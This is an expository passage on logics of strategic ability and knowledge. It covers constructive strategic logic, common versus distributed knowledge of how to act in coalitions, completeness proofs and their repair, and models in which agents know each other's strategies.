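Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020), in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, give a small example. Two agents want to meet, and it is 3 p.m. in Greenwich. Agent 1 doesn't know whether she is in Paris or London, and can go to the meeting now or in an hour. Agent 2 doesn't know whether it is winter or summer, and can go at 3 or at 4 local time. There are three possibilities:

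Paris, winter —1— London, winter —2— London, summer

| State | When they meet |
|---|---|
| Paris, winter | 1 goes now and 2 goes at 4 |
| London, winter | 1 goes now and 2 goes at 3, or 1 waits and 2 goes at 4 |
| London, summer | 1 goes now and 2 goes at 4 |

Suppose the agents are in Paris in winter. The only other state one link away is London in winter. If agent 1 goes now, and agent 2 goes at 4 in Paris and at 3 in a London winter, they meet in both states, so Ê_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X meet is true. London in summer is also reachable, and no single strategy makes them meet in all three states. Agent 1 has to go now in Paris, and therefore also in a London winter, because it can't distinguish the two. Agent 2 has to go at 4 in a London summer, and therefore also in a London winter, for the same reason. But in a London winter they don't meet if agent 1 goes now and agent 2 goes at 4. So Ĉ_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X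 meet is false, although C_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X meet is true.

A formula can combine standard and constructive operators. K_a K̂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a knows that b knows how to win. K̂_a K̂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩F win means that a can identify a strategy that b knows will win. The card game's two-link condition is Ê_{a,b} Ê_{a,b}⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win.

In another example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, consultants look for a strategy for a company that must decide when to start production. The market moves from a bad phase to one that suits small firms, then to an oligopoly, then back to the bad phase. The company cannot tell the phases apart. One consultant recognises only the oligopoly, and another recognises only the bad phase. In the phase that suits small firms, neither consultant alone can recommend a strategy that is sure to succeed, but together they can identify the phase and tell the company to produce on its own.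 So D̂_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩F success is true in that phase, where c is the company.

That formula is false in the bad phase. The company has to wait first and produce later, but it has no memory, and a uniform strategy makes it do the same thing in every phase. The consultants can still help if the company calls them twice, as D̂_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩X D̂_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩F success expresses.

Wilfrid Hodges evaluated formulas of another logic at sets in 1997, as *From IF to BI* (2011) recounts, though Jamroga and Ågotnes believed that nobody had used this kind of semantics before them. Hodges's sets, now called *teams*, contained assignments of values to variables. He needed sets because one cannot tell from a single assignment whether one variable depends on another. Likewise, one cannot tell from an agent's action at a single state whether its strategy is uniform.

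### Weak and strong validity

A formula is *weakly valid* if it is true at every state of every model, and *strongly valid* if it is true at every nonempty set of states of every model. Strong validity implies weak validity, because truth at a state q is truth at the set {q}. Jamroga and Ågotnes take the weakly valid formulas to be the laws of CSL.

The following formula is only weakly valid:

K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp

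At a single state it is an instance of the truth principle for ordinary knowledge. It can fail at a set of states, such as {q1, q2} when the robber faces a safe with code 0 at q1 and code 1 at q2, and p is *open*. The left side is true there because some digit opens the safe at each state, but the right side is false because no single digit opens it at both.

The difference matters when a constructive operator precedes the formula. Putting K̂_r before the robber's instance of the formula makes the result false at q1, because K̂_r moves evaluation from {q1} to {q1, q2}. So we can infer K̂_a φ from φ when φ is strongly valid, but not when φ is only weakly valid.

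The same limit applies to replacing a formula with an equivalent one. Jamroga and Ågotnes show this with the temporal operator U, "until". The formula φ U ψ holds when ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every state before that. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) is true at Q exactly when φ is true at each member of Q separately, so at a single state it is equivalent to φ. The two formulas are not interchangeable inside a constructive operator, because K̂_A⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) is equivalent to the standard K_A φ, and the same holds for Ĉ_A and C_A. Standard knowledge can therefore be defined from constructive knowledge, and the difference between knowing how and knowing that one can may be expressed as a difference between two formulas that are only weakly equivalent.

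### Which principles of knowledge hold

The table gives Jamroga and Ågotnes's results for the principles of S5, the logic of ordinary knowledge with equivalence relations. In each column, □ stands for the operator at the top. "Yes" means strongly valid, and "no" means not even weakly valid.

| Principle | Ĉ_A | D̂_A | Ê_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| D: ¬□⊥ | yes | yes | yes |
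| T (truth): □φ → φ | no | no | no |
| 4 (positive introspection): □φ → □□φ | yes | yes | no |
| 5 (negative introspection): ¬□φ → □¬□φ | yes | yes | no |
| B: φ → □¬□¬φ | no | no | no |

K, D, 4 and 5 make up KD45, a common logic of belief. That logic lacks the truth principle because beliefs can be false. The principle fails here for a different reason, which has to do with negation.

An atomic proposition is true at a set when it is true at every member, so ¬p is true at a set whenever p is false at some member. In the carriage model at q0, robot 1 considers q0 and q2 possible. The proposition pos0 is false at q2, so ¬pos0 is true at {q0, q2}, and K̂_1 ¬pos0 is true at q0. But the carriage is at position 0, so K̂_1 ¬pos0 → ¬pos0 is false at q0. A constructive operator only changes the set at which evaluation continues, so K̂_1 ¬φ is always equivalent to ¬K̂_1 φ. K̂_1 ¬pos0 therefore means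 only that robot 1 does not know that the carriage is at position 0, and the robot has not made a mistake.

All three group operators pass through negation, conjunction and implication in this way, which is why K holds. This also simplifies the other principles. B becomes φ → □□φ, which fails when φ is pos0. Principle 5 for φ becomes principle 4 for ¬φ, so the two hold or fail together. Both hold for Ĉ_A because the states reachable from the reachable states are the same set of states. Both fail for Ê_A because a second link can lead to new states. In Paris in winter, Ê_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X meet is true, but adding a second Ê_{1,2} in front makes it false.

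### Restoring the truth principle

Jamroga and Ågotnes restore truth by limiting where negation may occur. In their restricted language, CSL⁻, some operator other than conjunction must stand between a constructive operator and any negation in its scope. This excludes K̂_a ¬p but allows K̂_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X¬p, which means a knows how to make p false in the next state.

The formulas that may now follow a constructive operator are all *downward closed*, meaning that if one is true at a set, it is true at every nonempty subset. Atomic propositions clearly have this property. A strategy that works from every state in a set works from every state in a subset, and the links from a subset lead only to states that the links from the whole set also reach. Conjunction preserves the property. If Ĉ_A φ is true at Q, then by the clause φ is true at the set R of states reachable from Q. Every state has a link to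 itself, so Q is a subset of R, and φ is true at Q by downward closure. The argument for Ê_A and D̂_A is the same.

The restriction does not reduce expressive power, since one can always move a forbidden negation in front of the constructive operator. But Jamroga and Ågotnes decline to call the result S5, because principles K and 5, as the table states them, are no longer formulas of the language, and substituting one formula for another can produce an expression the grammar excludes.

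Ability formulas are downward closed, but such a formula may be true at two sets and false at their union, as with {q1} and {q2} for the robber. *The flattening operator in team-based logics* (2025) observes that a formula is closed under both subsets and unions exactly when it is *flat*, meaning true at a set just when it is true at each member. In *Possible and impossible conditionals for team logics* (2026), all formulas of classical propositional logic are flat, including negations, so "not p" requires p to be false at every member. Jamroga and Ågotnes also consider a negation of this kind, ∼φ, which they call strong negation.

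If ∼ is the only negation in the language, every formula is downward closed and the truth principle holds throughout. Jamroga and Ågotnes prove that this language can also express everything CSL can express at single states. However, principle K fails for the implication defined from ∼, which compares φ and ψ at one state at a time. At q1, K̂_r(⊤ → ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open) and K̂_r ⊤ are true, but K̂_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is false. This seems the more natural result, because a robber who knows that each code has a digit that opens the safe should not be able to deduce which digit to type.

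### Checking formulas in finite models

Model checking for CSL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for ATOL, even when testing a formula at a set of states. To check Ĉ_A φ, a program follows links until it has found all reachable states, then tests φ at that set. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, it guesses one uniform strategy, as for ATOL, and checks that it achieves the goal from every state in the set. *I Would If I Could* (2026) adapts this method to a logic in which updates can change the strategies available to a coalition, so the program must work out the effect of an update before it tests any ability within the update's scope.

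One can also express common knowledge of how to act without evaluating formulas at sets. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes each agent's strategy part of the state and lets formulas quantify over states. Formulas can then express that, for some state x, A has common knowledge, in the ordinary sense, that φ results if A plays the strategies it has in x. Checking formulas of the full logic is harder. It is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, but checking a fragment that keeps this quantifier takes only polynomial memory.

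### A strategy for every depth but none for all

Huang and van der Meyden's formula shows where constructive common knowledge could differ from the infinite list of levels. For a fixed strategy, the three standard definitions of "it is common knowledge that this strategy works" agree. But Ĉ_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ requires a single strategy that works at every depth, while the list Ê_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, Ê_A^2⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, … allows a different strategy at each depth. Ĉ_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ implies every formula in the list, since a strategy that works from all reachable states works from those within k links, for every k.

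The converse fails in a model that one can build directly from the definitions. Its states form an endless row, with links that belong alternately to agents a and b:

s0 —a— s1 —b— s2 —a— s3 —b— …

After one round, play moves to one of two further states, *win* or *lose*, and stays there. At each s_n both agents name a natural number, and uniformity requires each agent to name the same number throughout a cell. Let c_n be the number named for the cell that contains s_(n−1) and s_n, so that a names c_1, c_3, … and b names c_2, c_4, …. At every s_n with n ≥ 1, the agents therefore name c_n and c_(n+1), and they win if c_n > c_(n+1) and lose otherwise. At s0 they always win.

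For any k, the states within k links of s0 are s0, …, s_k, and a strategy wins at all of them if c_1 > c_2 > … > c_(k+1). The numbers k, k − 1, …, 0 satisfy this, so Ê_{a,b}^k⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is true at s0 for every k. A strategy that wins at every reachable state would need c_1 > c_2 > c_3 > … without end. No such strategy exists, because a descending sequence of natural numbers that starts at c_1 has at most c_1 + 1 terms. Ĉ_{a,b}⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is therefore false at s0.

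The strategy for depth k loses at s_(k+1) because its last number is 0, which is not greater than any number the agents can name. Starting from a higher number only moves the losing state further along the row. Yet it is common knowledge that the agents can win, because at any one state they can name 1 and 0 in the right order.

Here the fixed-point definition agrees with the list, not with reachability. CSL evaluates formulas at sets of states, so a solution of X = Ê_A(φ ∧ X) is a collection of such sets. If Q belongs to a solution, then φ is true at the set Q′ of states one link from Q, and Q′ also belongs to the solution. Repeating this shows that φ is true at the set of states within k links of Q, for every k. Conversely, the sets Q with this property form a solution, since Q′ has the property whenever Q does. The largest solution therefore contains exactly the sets where the whole list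 is true. When φ is ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win, the largest solution contains {s0}, even though Ĉ_{a,b} φ is false there.

### With finitely many actions they agree again

The example depends on the unlimited supply of numbers. If each member of A has only finitely many actions at each state, reachability and the list are equivalent for one-step goals, so Ĉ_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true at q whenever Ê_A^k⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true at q for every k.

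In the proof, a uniform strategy for A is a list of choices, one for each cell of each member. For every reachable state t, let W_t be the set of uniform strategies that ensure Xφ from t. Only the actions at t affect the next state, so whether a strategy belongs to W_t depends on finitely many of its choices, one per member of A.

Each choice has finitely many options, so the space of strategies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Since each W_t depends on finitely many choices, compactness implies that all the W_t have a common member if every finite selection of them does. For any finite selection, the corresponding states t all lie within k links of q for some k, so the strategy for depth k belongs to every selected set. One strategy therefore belongs to every W_t, and it ensures Xφ from every reachable state.

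When the choices can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, we can build the strategy one choice at a time. Let S_k be a strategy that works to depth k. The first choice has finitely many options, so infinitely many of the S_k pick the same one. We fix that option and discard the S_k that pick another. Infinitely many of the rest agree on the second choice, and so on. At any reachable state t, the resulting strategy acts just like infinitely many of the S_k, including some that work to a depth that covers t. With unlimited numbers the first step fails, because c_1 must be at least k at depth k, so no value of c_1 works for infinitely many depths.

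If the agents may name only the numbers from 0 to N, they have a strategy for each depth up to N but none for depth N + 1, which would need N + 2 different numbers.

The result also holds for goals of the form Gφ. If a strategy fails to keep φ true, it fails after finitely many steps, and any strategy that makes the same choices in those steps fails too. The strategy found above agrees with infinitely many of the S_k on any finite set of choices, so it cannot fail at a state that they cover.

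For Fφ the result is false, even with two actions. Instead of naming a number, the agents now count rounds. From s_1 and every later state, each agent either continues or stops in each round, and its number is how many rounds it continues before stopping. Agents know which round it is but, as before, cannot tell neighbouring states of the row apart. At s_n they win if the agent responsible for c_(n+1) stops while the other continues, and they lose if the other stops first or both stop together. Every finite depth again has a winning strategy. To win everywhere, the agents would need c_2, c_3, … to be finite, since play at s_n reaches *win* only if someone stops. Each of these numbers would also have to be smaller than the one before, which is impossible because natural numbers cannot decrease forever.

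## Larger groups can do more and commonly know less

If every member of A belongs to B, then B can do everything A can do, and often more. But every chain of links for A is also a chain for B, so every state reachable for A is also reachable for B. Therefore C_B φ → C_A φ is valid, and a group that admits a member can lose common knowledge but never gain any. Distributed knowledge works the other way. Each new member can only help to exclude states, so D_A φ → D_B φ is valid.

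Thus, as a group grows, it can do more but its members commonly know less. This is a problem for any logic in which what a group can do depends on what its members commonly know.

### An axiom that links power to common knowledge

In epistemic coalition logic a group can have an ability without knowing it, as the two people at the unbolted door do not commonly know that they can open it. Ågotnes and Alechina also study a stronger logic with this additional axiom, for every nonempty A:

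[A]φ → C_A[A]φ

The converse is valid even without the axiom, so with the axiom a group can ensure φ exactly when it commonly knows that it can. The axiom corresponds to the condition on models that if t is reachable from s for A, then A can force the same sets of states at t as at s.

The robber's safe satisfies the condition because he can force either *open* or *jail* whether the code is 0 or 1, although the digit he must type for each outcome depends on the code. The axiom therefore concerns knowing that one can force an outcome, not knowing how. The carriage model violates the condition. Robot 1 cannot tell q0 from q2. At q0 it can keep the carriage out of position 2 by pushing, but at q2 the carriage may stay at position 2 whatever robot 1 does.

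The axiom has consequences for agents outside the coalition that has the power. For any two agents i and j:

1. [i]φ → [i,j]φ, by the law of larger coalitions.
2. [i,j]φ → C_{i,j}[i,j]φ, by the new axiom.
3. C_{i,j}[i,j]φ → K_j[i,j]φ, because common knowledge implies that each member knows.

Hence [i]φ → K_j[i,j]φ. If i alone can ensure φ, then every other agent j knows that i and j together can.

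Another consequence concerns what is unavoidable:

1. ¬[∅]φ → [Agt]¬φ. If φ is avoidable, all the agents together can avoid it. This is the maximality axiom.
2. [Agt]¬φ → C_Agt[Agt]¬φ, by the new axiom.
3. [Agt]¬φ → ¬[∅]φ, by superadditivity and liveness. C_Agt preserves provable implications, so C_Agt[Agt]¬φ → C_Agt ¬[∅]φ.
4. Together these give ¬[∅]φ → C_Agt ¬[∅]φ. If φ is avoidable, that is common knowledge among all agents.
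5. Now suppose φ is unavoidable at s but avoidable at some state t reachable from s. By line 4, φ is avoidable at every state reachable from t. Links run both ways, so s is one of them, which is a contradiction. Hence [∅]φ → C_Agt[∅]φ.

Therefore, if something is bound to happen next, it is common knowledge among all agents that it is bound to happen. In the models, every state reachable for Agt has the same possible next states. So even agents who are unsure which state they are in always know which states can come next.

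Neither consequence seems acceptable as a general law. One would imply that if a locksmith can open a safe alone, then a stranger who has never heard of the locksmith knows that the two of them can open it. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a simple counterexample to the other. Two agents vote on the next state, and at state v the proposition p will be true next however they vote. Agent a cannot tell v from a state u, and agent b cannot tell v from a state u′, so neither knows that p is unavoidable. The axiom is reasonable only for models in which the facts that agents are unsure about do not affect anyone's power.

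The stranger j, however, need not know that i can ensure φ alone. Suppose that at s agent i decides alone whether the pair wins or loses, while at t they win if they choose the same action and lose otherwise. Agent j cannot tell s from t. The axiom holds in this model because the pair can force either result at both states, j alone can force neither result at either state, and i can tell the states apart. At s, j knows that the two of them can win but does not know that i can win alone.

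### The completeness proof and its gap

Ågotnes and Alechina state that the axioms of epistemic coalition logic, together with the new one, prove every formula valid in the models that satisfy the condition. Their proof again filters the canonical model into a finite one but changes the definition of power. A coalition A other than Agt can force X at a finite state x only if [A]δ_X belongs to every canonical state whose part is reachable from x for A. This gives A the same powers at all states reachable for A, as the condition requires.

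The step for superadditivity is faulty. It has to show that if disjoint coalitions A and B can force X and Y respectively, then A ∪ B can force X ∩ Y. The printed argument uses one symbol for three different reachability relations. The assumptions cover only the states reachable for A and those reachable for B, but the conclusion concerns all states reachable for A ∪ B, which may include others.

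The finite model can violate superadditivity. Suppose there are three agents, the formula is [1]p ∧ [2]q, and x is a finite state that contains both conjuncts. The only formula in the closure about agent 1's knowledge is K_1 C_{1}[1]p, which is equivalent to [1]p in this logic. Agent 1 therefore has a link from x to a state y that contains [1]p but not [2]q. Every state reachable from x for agent 1 contains [1]p, so agent 1 can force p at x. By the same argument, agent 2 can force q at x. But y is also reachable from x for {1,2}, and some canonical state whose part is y does not contain [1,2](p ∧ q). One example is a canonical state where q can never become true. By the definition, agents 1 and 2 together therefore cannot force p ∧ q at x.

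The theorem still holds, because fixing a list of goals in advance repairs the construction. The goals β are the Boolean combinations of subformulas of the given formula, of which there are finitely many up to equivalence. Before forming the finite states, we add the formulas [A]β for every coalition A, and C_A[A]β and K_a C_A[A]β for every nonempty A and each member a of A. A coalition A other than Agt can force X at x when x contains [A]β for some β on the list that is true only at states in X. As in the canonical model, Agt can force X when the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X.

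Superadditivity follows from its axiom. If x contains [A]β and [B]γ, it also contains [A ∪ B](β ∧ γ), because β ∧ γ is on the list too. The condition on powers holds because [A]β implies C_A[A]β, and C_A[A]β is preserved along every chain of links for A. For Agt, we use the equivalence of [∅]β and ¬[Agt]¬β.

The 2015 paper left two questions open. One was the complexity of satisfiability under the new axiom, which Ågotnes and Alechina conjecture to be EXPTIME-complete. For two or more agents, the lower bound follows from ordinary common-knowledge logic, which is already EXPTIME-hard. The truth of a formula without coalition operators does not depend on the coalitions' powers, so one can give every coalition the same powers at all states. The upper bound is harder to prove because the repaired finite model yields a decision procedure, but its list of goals is far too long for exponential time.

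The other question was whether the logic is complete when [A]φ → D_A[A]φ replaces the common-knowledge axiom. They conjecture that it is, and the repair seems to show this. It adds D_A[A]β to the closure and then copies states as in the proof for distributed knowledge without the axiom. If two copies are linked for every member of A, then the D_A relation holds between their originals, and A has the same powers at both originals.

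Later work was mostly on logics of knowing how. Naumov and Tao prove completeness for one such logic, based on distributed knowledge, and leave common knowledge to future research.

### How a new member can destroy know-how

Knowing how, in the version indexed by C(A), requires one strategy that works from every state reachable for the coalition A. This operator satisfies the linking law without any special axiom, so if A commonly knows how to ensure φ, it commonly knows that it knows how. The law of larger coalitions fails for this operator. If it held, the stranger would again know about the locksmith.

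Two states are enough for a countermodel. Let p be true at s and false at t, and let every combination of actions leave the state unchanged. Agent a can tell s from t, and agent b cannot:

s —b— t

At s, agent a has to consider only s, where every action ensures p, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩_C({a}) Xp is true at s. Both s and t are reachable for {a,b}, and no action ensures p from t, so ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩_C({a,b}) Xp is false at s, although a belongs to both coalitions.

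Superadditivity fails in the same model. Agent a knows how to ensure p, and agent b knows how to ensure ⊤, which any action ensures. But together they do not commonly know how to ensure p ∧ ⊤. Indexing by E(A) instead of C(A) does not restore superadditivity, since t is only one link away.

*Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) illustrates the failure with a variant of the shell game. A shuffler puts a ball under the left or the right shell. One guesser sees where it goes and then picks a shell. A second guesser sees nothing and does nothing. If a coalition's ability has to be general or common knowledge among its members, the first guesser can win alone, but the two guessers together cannot. Jiang and colleagues consider this counterintuitive and reject such definitions.

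Their complaint is fair if the operator is supposed to measure power. The first guesser's strategy works whatever the second one does, so it still works after the second has joined. Similarly, if A knows how to ensure φ and a disjoint B knows how to ensure ψ, they achieve both goals when each group carries out its own strategy. But the larger group lacks common knowledge that the result is certain.

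One could therefore define a weaker ability for coalitions that divide their work. A coalition A can achieve φ by subteams if it contains disjoint groups that each commonly know how to reach a goal of their own, and these goals together imply φ. Both laws hold for this ability, because a larger coalition can keep the old subteams and two disjoint coalitions can combine theirs. However, the coalition as a whole may not know that its subteams will succeed.

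Extra members can also bring enough power to outweigh the extra links. Naumov and Tao describe three agents a, b and c who choose the next state by majority vote between L and R. For p to come about, the vote must be L at state u and R at states v and u′. Agent a cannot tell u from v, agent c cannot tell v from u′, and agent b cannot tell any of the three states apart. They use the example for distributed knowledge, but it is just as useful for common knowledge.

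For every pair of agents, all three states are reachable. To be sure of the result, a pair must vote LL at u and RR at v. In each pair at least one agent cannot tell u from v, so no pair commonly knows how to ensure p. All three together do:

| Agent | Vote at u | Vote at v | Vote at u′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | L | L | L |
| b | R | R | R |
| c | L | R | R |
| Majority | L | R | R |

The votes of a and b cancel out, so c decides, and c can tell u from the other two states. Each agent votes the same way at states it cannot tell apart, so the strategy is uniform. The larger group has no more states to consider than the pairs did, and it controls one more vote.

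### Keeping the tested states fixed, or pooling information

Both laws hold again if the coalition that acts grows while the group that must identify the strategy stays the same. Let Γ be that group, and let R be the set of states reachable for Γ from the current state.

For goals in the next state, the original proofs for coalition logic then work at all the states in R at once if we replace single joint actions with uniform strategies.

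A fixed Γ suits an organisation in which a boss or a headquarters committee tells everybody else what to do, an arrangement Jamroga and Ågotnes suggest. New staff who only follow instructions do not add to the uncertainty at headquarters. Setting Γ = B also gives a version of the first law for common knowledge: if B commonly knows how its subgroup A can ensure φ, then B commonly knows how B can ensure φ.

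The proofs still work if the set of tested states varies with the coalition, as long as every state tested for the larger coalition is also tested for each smaller one. Distributed knowledge meets this condition, because if no member of A ∪ B can exclude a state, then no member of A or of B can exclude it.

| States at which the strategy must work | Effect of adding members to the coalition | Larger coalitions | Superadditivity |
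|---|---|---|---|
| The actual state only | none | holds | holds |
| E(A): one link away | may add states | fails | fails |
| C(A): all reachable states | may add states | fails | fails |
| C(Γ), with Γ fixed | none | holds | holds |
| D(A): no member can exclude them | may remove states | holds | holds |

Naumov and Tao build their logic on the last row, with H_A φ for know-how about the next state. Their axiom of epistemic cooperation, for disjoint A and B, is:

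H_A(φ → ψ) → (H_B φ → H_{A∪B} ψ)

The law of larger coalitions is then a theorem. Suppose A ⊆ B. The formula φ → φ is a tautology, so every coalition knows how to ensure it, including B \ A. Applying the Cooperation axiom to B \ A and A gives H_A φ → H_B φ. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) contains the same axiom and derivation for agents who remember earlier states and their own earlier actions.

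The linking law H_A φ → K_A H_A φ, where K_A stands for distributed knowledge, is also a theorem of the 2018 system. Here the law causes no problem when the group includes a stranger. The locksmith's know-how implies only that the locksmith and the stranger would know about it if they pooled their information, and the locksmith's own information is enough for that.

Unavoidable events also cause no problem for H, because H treats the empty coalition as knowing nothing. Ågotnes and Alechina's axiom for single agents, [i]φ → K_i[i]φ, still has the odd consequence that if an event is unavoidable, every agent knows it can ensure that event. Every coalition can ensure what is unavoidable, so [∅]φ implies [i]φ and therefore K_i[i]φ. In Naumov and Tao's logic, the empty coalition cannot tell any two states apart, so H_∅ φ holds only if φ is unavoidable from every state of the model, not just the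 current one.

As with the gang of robbers, the choice between distributed and common knowledge depends on whether the members can talk. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, argue that common knowledge is irrelevant to coalitions that can deliberate before acting. In one of their examples, a lamp is off. A blind agent can toggle the switch but does not know whether the lamp is on, and a lame agent can see the lamp but cannot reach the switch. If they talk, the blind agent learns that toggling will turn the lamp on. If they don't, the blind agent must do the same thing whether the lamp is on or off, so no strategy leaves the lamp on from both reachable states.

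The two accounts agree once the members of A have told each other everything they know. Each member then keeps only the links that all of them had. Any two states joined by a chain of these links are also joined by a single link, so the states reachable afterwards are exactly those that no member could exclude before. For a goal in the next state, A has know-how indexed by D(A) before the conversation exactly when it has know-how indexed by C(A) after it. The law of larger coalitions fails for common knowledge because adding a member to the group does not involve telling that member anything.

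### Plans of different lengths

Pooling information does not preserve superadditivity in every setting. In *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025), a group knows how to achieve φ if it has a finite plan that is certain to end in a state where φ is true. At each step, the members may use their combined knowledge. A group can have actions that none of its members has, such as moving a heavy couch around a corner. It can also use the actions of its subgroups, separately or at the same time. For example, two researchers may together know how to prove a theorem when one can prove a lemma and the other can derive the theorem from it.

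The law of larger coalitions is valid here. A larger group can copy the smaller group's plan, since members may stay idle and the larger group can distinguish every situation that the smaller one can. But superadditivity fails, and the failure has nothing to do with missing knowledge. Take three states in a row:

s → u → w

Agents 1 and 2 can each move the system one step along the row, alone or both at once, and both always know the state. Let p be true only at u and q only at w. Agent 1 knows how to achieve p (move once and stop), and agent 2 knows how to achieve q (move twice). No state satisfies both, so together they cannot achieve p ∧ q. Similarly, in ATL, if one agent can achieve Fp and another can achieve Fq, it doesn't follow that together they can achieve F(p ∧ q).

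Liu and Wang give another reason that applies even to one-step plans. Two actions can take place together only if some state is a possible result of both, and there may be no such state, as when one agent opens a door while another closes it. Wang and Dou's small model also violates the assumption that agents' actions can always be combined. Liu and Wang's system therefore cannot have superadditivity as an axiom, and it needs a separate axiom for the law of larger coalitions, which Naumov and Tao could derive from cooperation.

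## Common knowledge of the strategies themselves

In the argument about the gang of robbers, each cautious member played its part of a joint strategy only if it knew all the others were playing theirs. Coalition logic, ATEL and constructive strategic logic cannot express this condition, because their models specify which states an agent can tell apart but not which strategies the agents are playing. A formula can express that a group knows how to win, but not that its members know what the others will do.

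*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) puts the strategies into the model, along with a record of who knows whose strategy, who knows that someone else knows it, and so on.

### Informed and uninformed agents

Suppose agent b cannot see which action agent a takes. In an *uninformed semantics*, b considers possible every course of play that fits what b has observed. In an *informed semantics*, b also excludes any course of play in which an agent departs from the strategy it is using, so if a's strategy allows only one action, b knows which action a took.

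The two names come from Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*. They found that every extension of ATL with knowledge operators that they knew of was uninformed, as was Strategy Logic, a more expressive relative of ATL whose formulas name strategies and give them to agents. In the carriage model, for example, robot 1's link between q0 and q2 remains whatever strategies the robots follow. By contrast, work on distributed synthesis, the automatic construction of programs for several components that must meet a joint specification, was informed, though this was easy to miss. This work evaluated knowledge only over the courses of play that the constructed programs could produce, so in effect every component knew all the programs.

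Uninformed agents do not even know their own strategies. Maubert and Murano think this is right for an agent that carries out its strategy one step at a time and cannot tell what the strategy would have prescribed in other circumstances. If agents remember everything they observe and never change strategy, letting an agent know its own strategy amounts to letting it remember its own actions. Suppose two courses of play look the same to the agent, including its own actions. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action at each step of both, so the agent has followed the strategy in both or in neither.

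*Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies* (Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual semantics for Strategy Logic with knowledge mixes the two approaches. In its example, player 1 puts down a coin, heads or tails up, and then player 2 does the same. Each player sees only their own coin and follows a fixed strategy. Before the first move, player 1 knows whether the coins will match, because the usual clause for knowledge keeps both strategies fixed when evaluating what happens later. After both moves, player 1 no longer knows whether they match, because player 2's coin could show either side.

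They fix this by specifying, for each agent a, the set of agents whose strategies a knows. Agent a then knows a statement if it holds for all courses of play and all strategies that a cannot exclude. Player 1 knows the result afterwards if player 1 knows player 2's strategy, and knows it beforehand only if player 1 knows both strategies.

Knowing a strategy can also give an agent new abilities. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can make the coins match by answering heads with heads and tails with tails. This plan prescribes different actions in two situations that look the same to player 2. It still counts as uniform, because player 1's strategy rules out one of them.

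These sets are a fixed part of the model, so all the agents take for granted who knows whose strategy. The sets therefore cannot represent a case in which b knows a's strategy but a is unaware that b knows it.

### Information perspectives

Sierra Miranda and Studer replace the sets with an *information perspective*, a set I of words whose letters are agents. If the word ba is in I, then b knows a's strategy. If aba is in I, then a knows that b knows a's strategy. Each word has at least two letters, and no letter occurs twice in a row, because agents always know what they know. Every agent knows its own strategy without a word for it in I.

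Agent a's strategy is common knowledge in a group G when I contains every word that ends in a and whose earlier letters all belong to G. If G is {a, b}, these are the infinitely many words ba, aba, baba, ababa and so on. If any of them is missing from I, a's strategy is not common knowledge in G.

A perspective is *truthful* if deleting the first letter of a word in I always gives another word in I, as long as at least two letters remain. The perspective {aba} is not truthful, because a is convinced that b knows a's strategy, but b does not.

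The perspective I also has to be seen from each agent's side. Agent a's view of it, I[a], contains the words in I that begin with a, and every word w of at least two letters for which aw is in I. For example, let I be {ba, aba}. Then I[a] is also {ba, aba}, since aba begins with a and deleting its first letter gives ba. But I[b] is only {ba}, which means that b knows a's strategy but does not know that a is aware of this.

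### States and links

A state now contains more than a place in the game, so the places are called *positions*. A state is a triple (χ, I, ρ):

- χ is an *assignment*, which gives every agent a strategy.
- I is an information perspective.
- ρ is a *history*, the finite sequence of positions and joint actions so far.

A strategy can be any function from histories to actions, and it need not be uniform. Each agent has an equivalence relation on positions and another that links the actions it cannot tell apart. Agents have perfect recall, so two histories look the same to an agent only if they have the same length and look the same to it at every step.

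Agent a has a link from (χ, I, ρ) to (χ′, I′, ρ′) when five conditions hold:

1. χ and χ′ give the same strategy to a, and the same strategy to every agent whose strategy a knows according to I.
2. I′ contains every word in I[a].
3. ρ and ρ′ look the same to a.
4. In ρ, agent a and all the agents whose strategies a knows according to I have followed χ.
5. In ρ′, agent a and all the agents whose strategies a knows according to I′ have followed χ′.

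The first three conditions cover the three things an agent may be unsure about: the strategies, who knows them, and what has happened. The fourth removes all of a's links if, in the actual history, someone whose strategy a knows has departed from it. The fifth excludes other histories in which this happens, which lets agents draw conclusions from the strategies they know.

K_a and C_G have their usual truth clauses, applied to these links. C_G φ still requires φ at every state reachable for G, but a chain of links can now pass through different assignments and perspectives as well as different histories. Even a game with a single position has infinitely many states.

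Xφ is true at (χ, I, ρ) when φ is true after one more round in which every agent follows χ. The perspective stays the same, so play never adds a word to it. The language has no ability operator, and its formulas describe what happens under the strategies in χ, not what a coalition could achieve with other strategies.

### Which principles of knowledge hold

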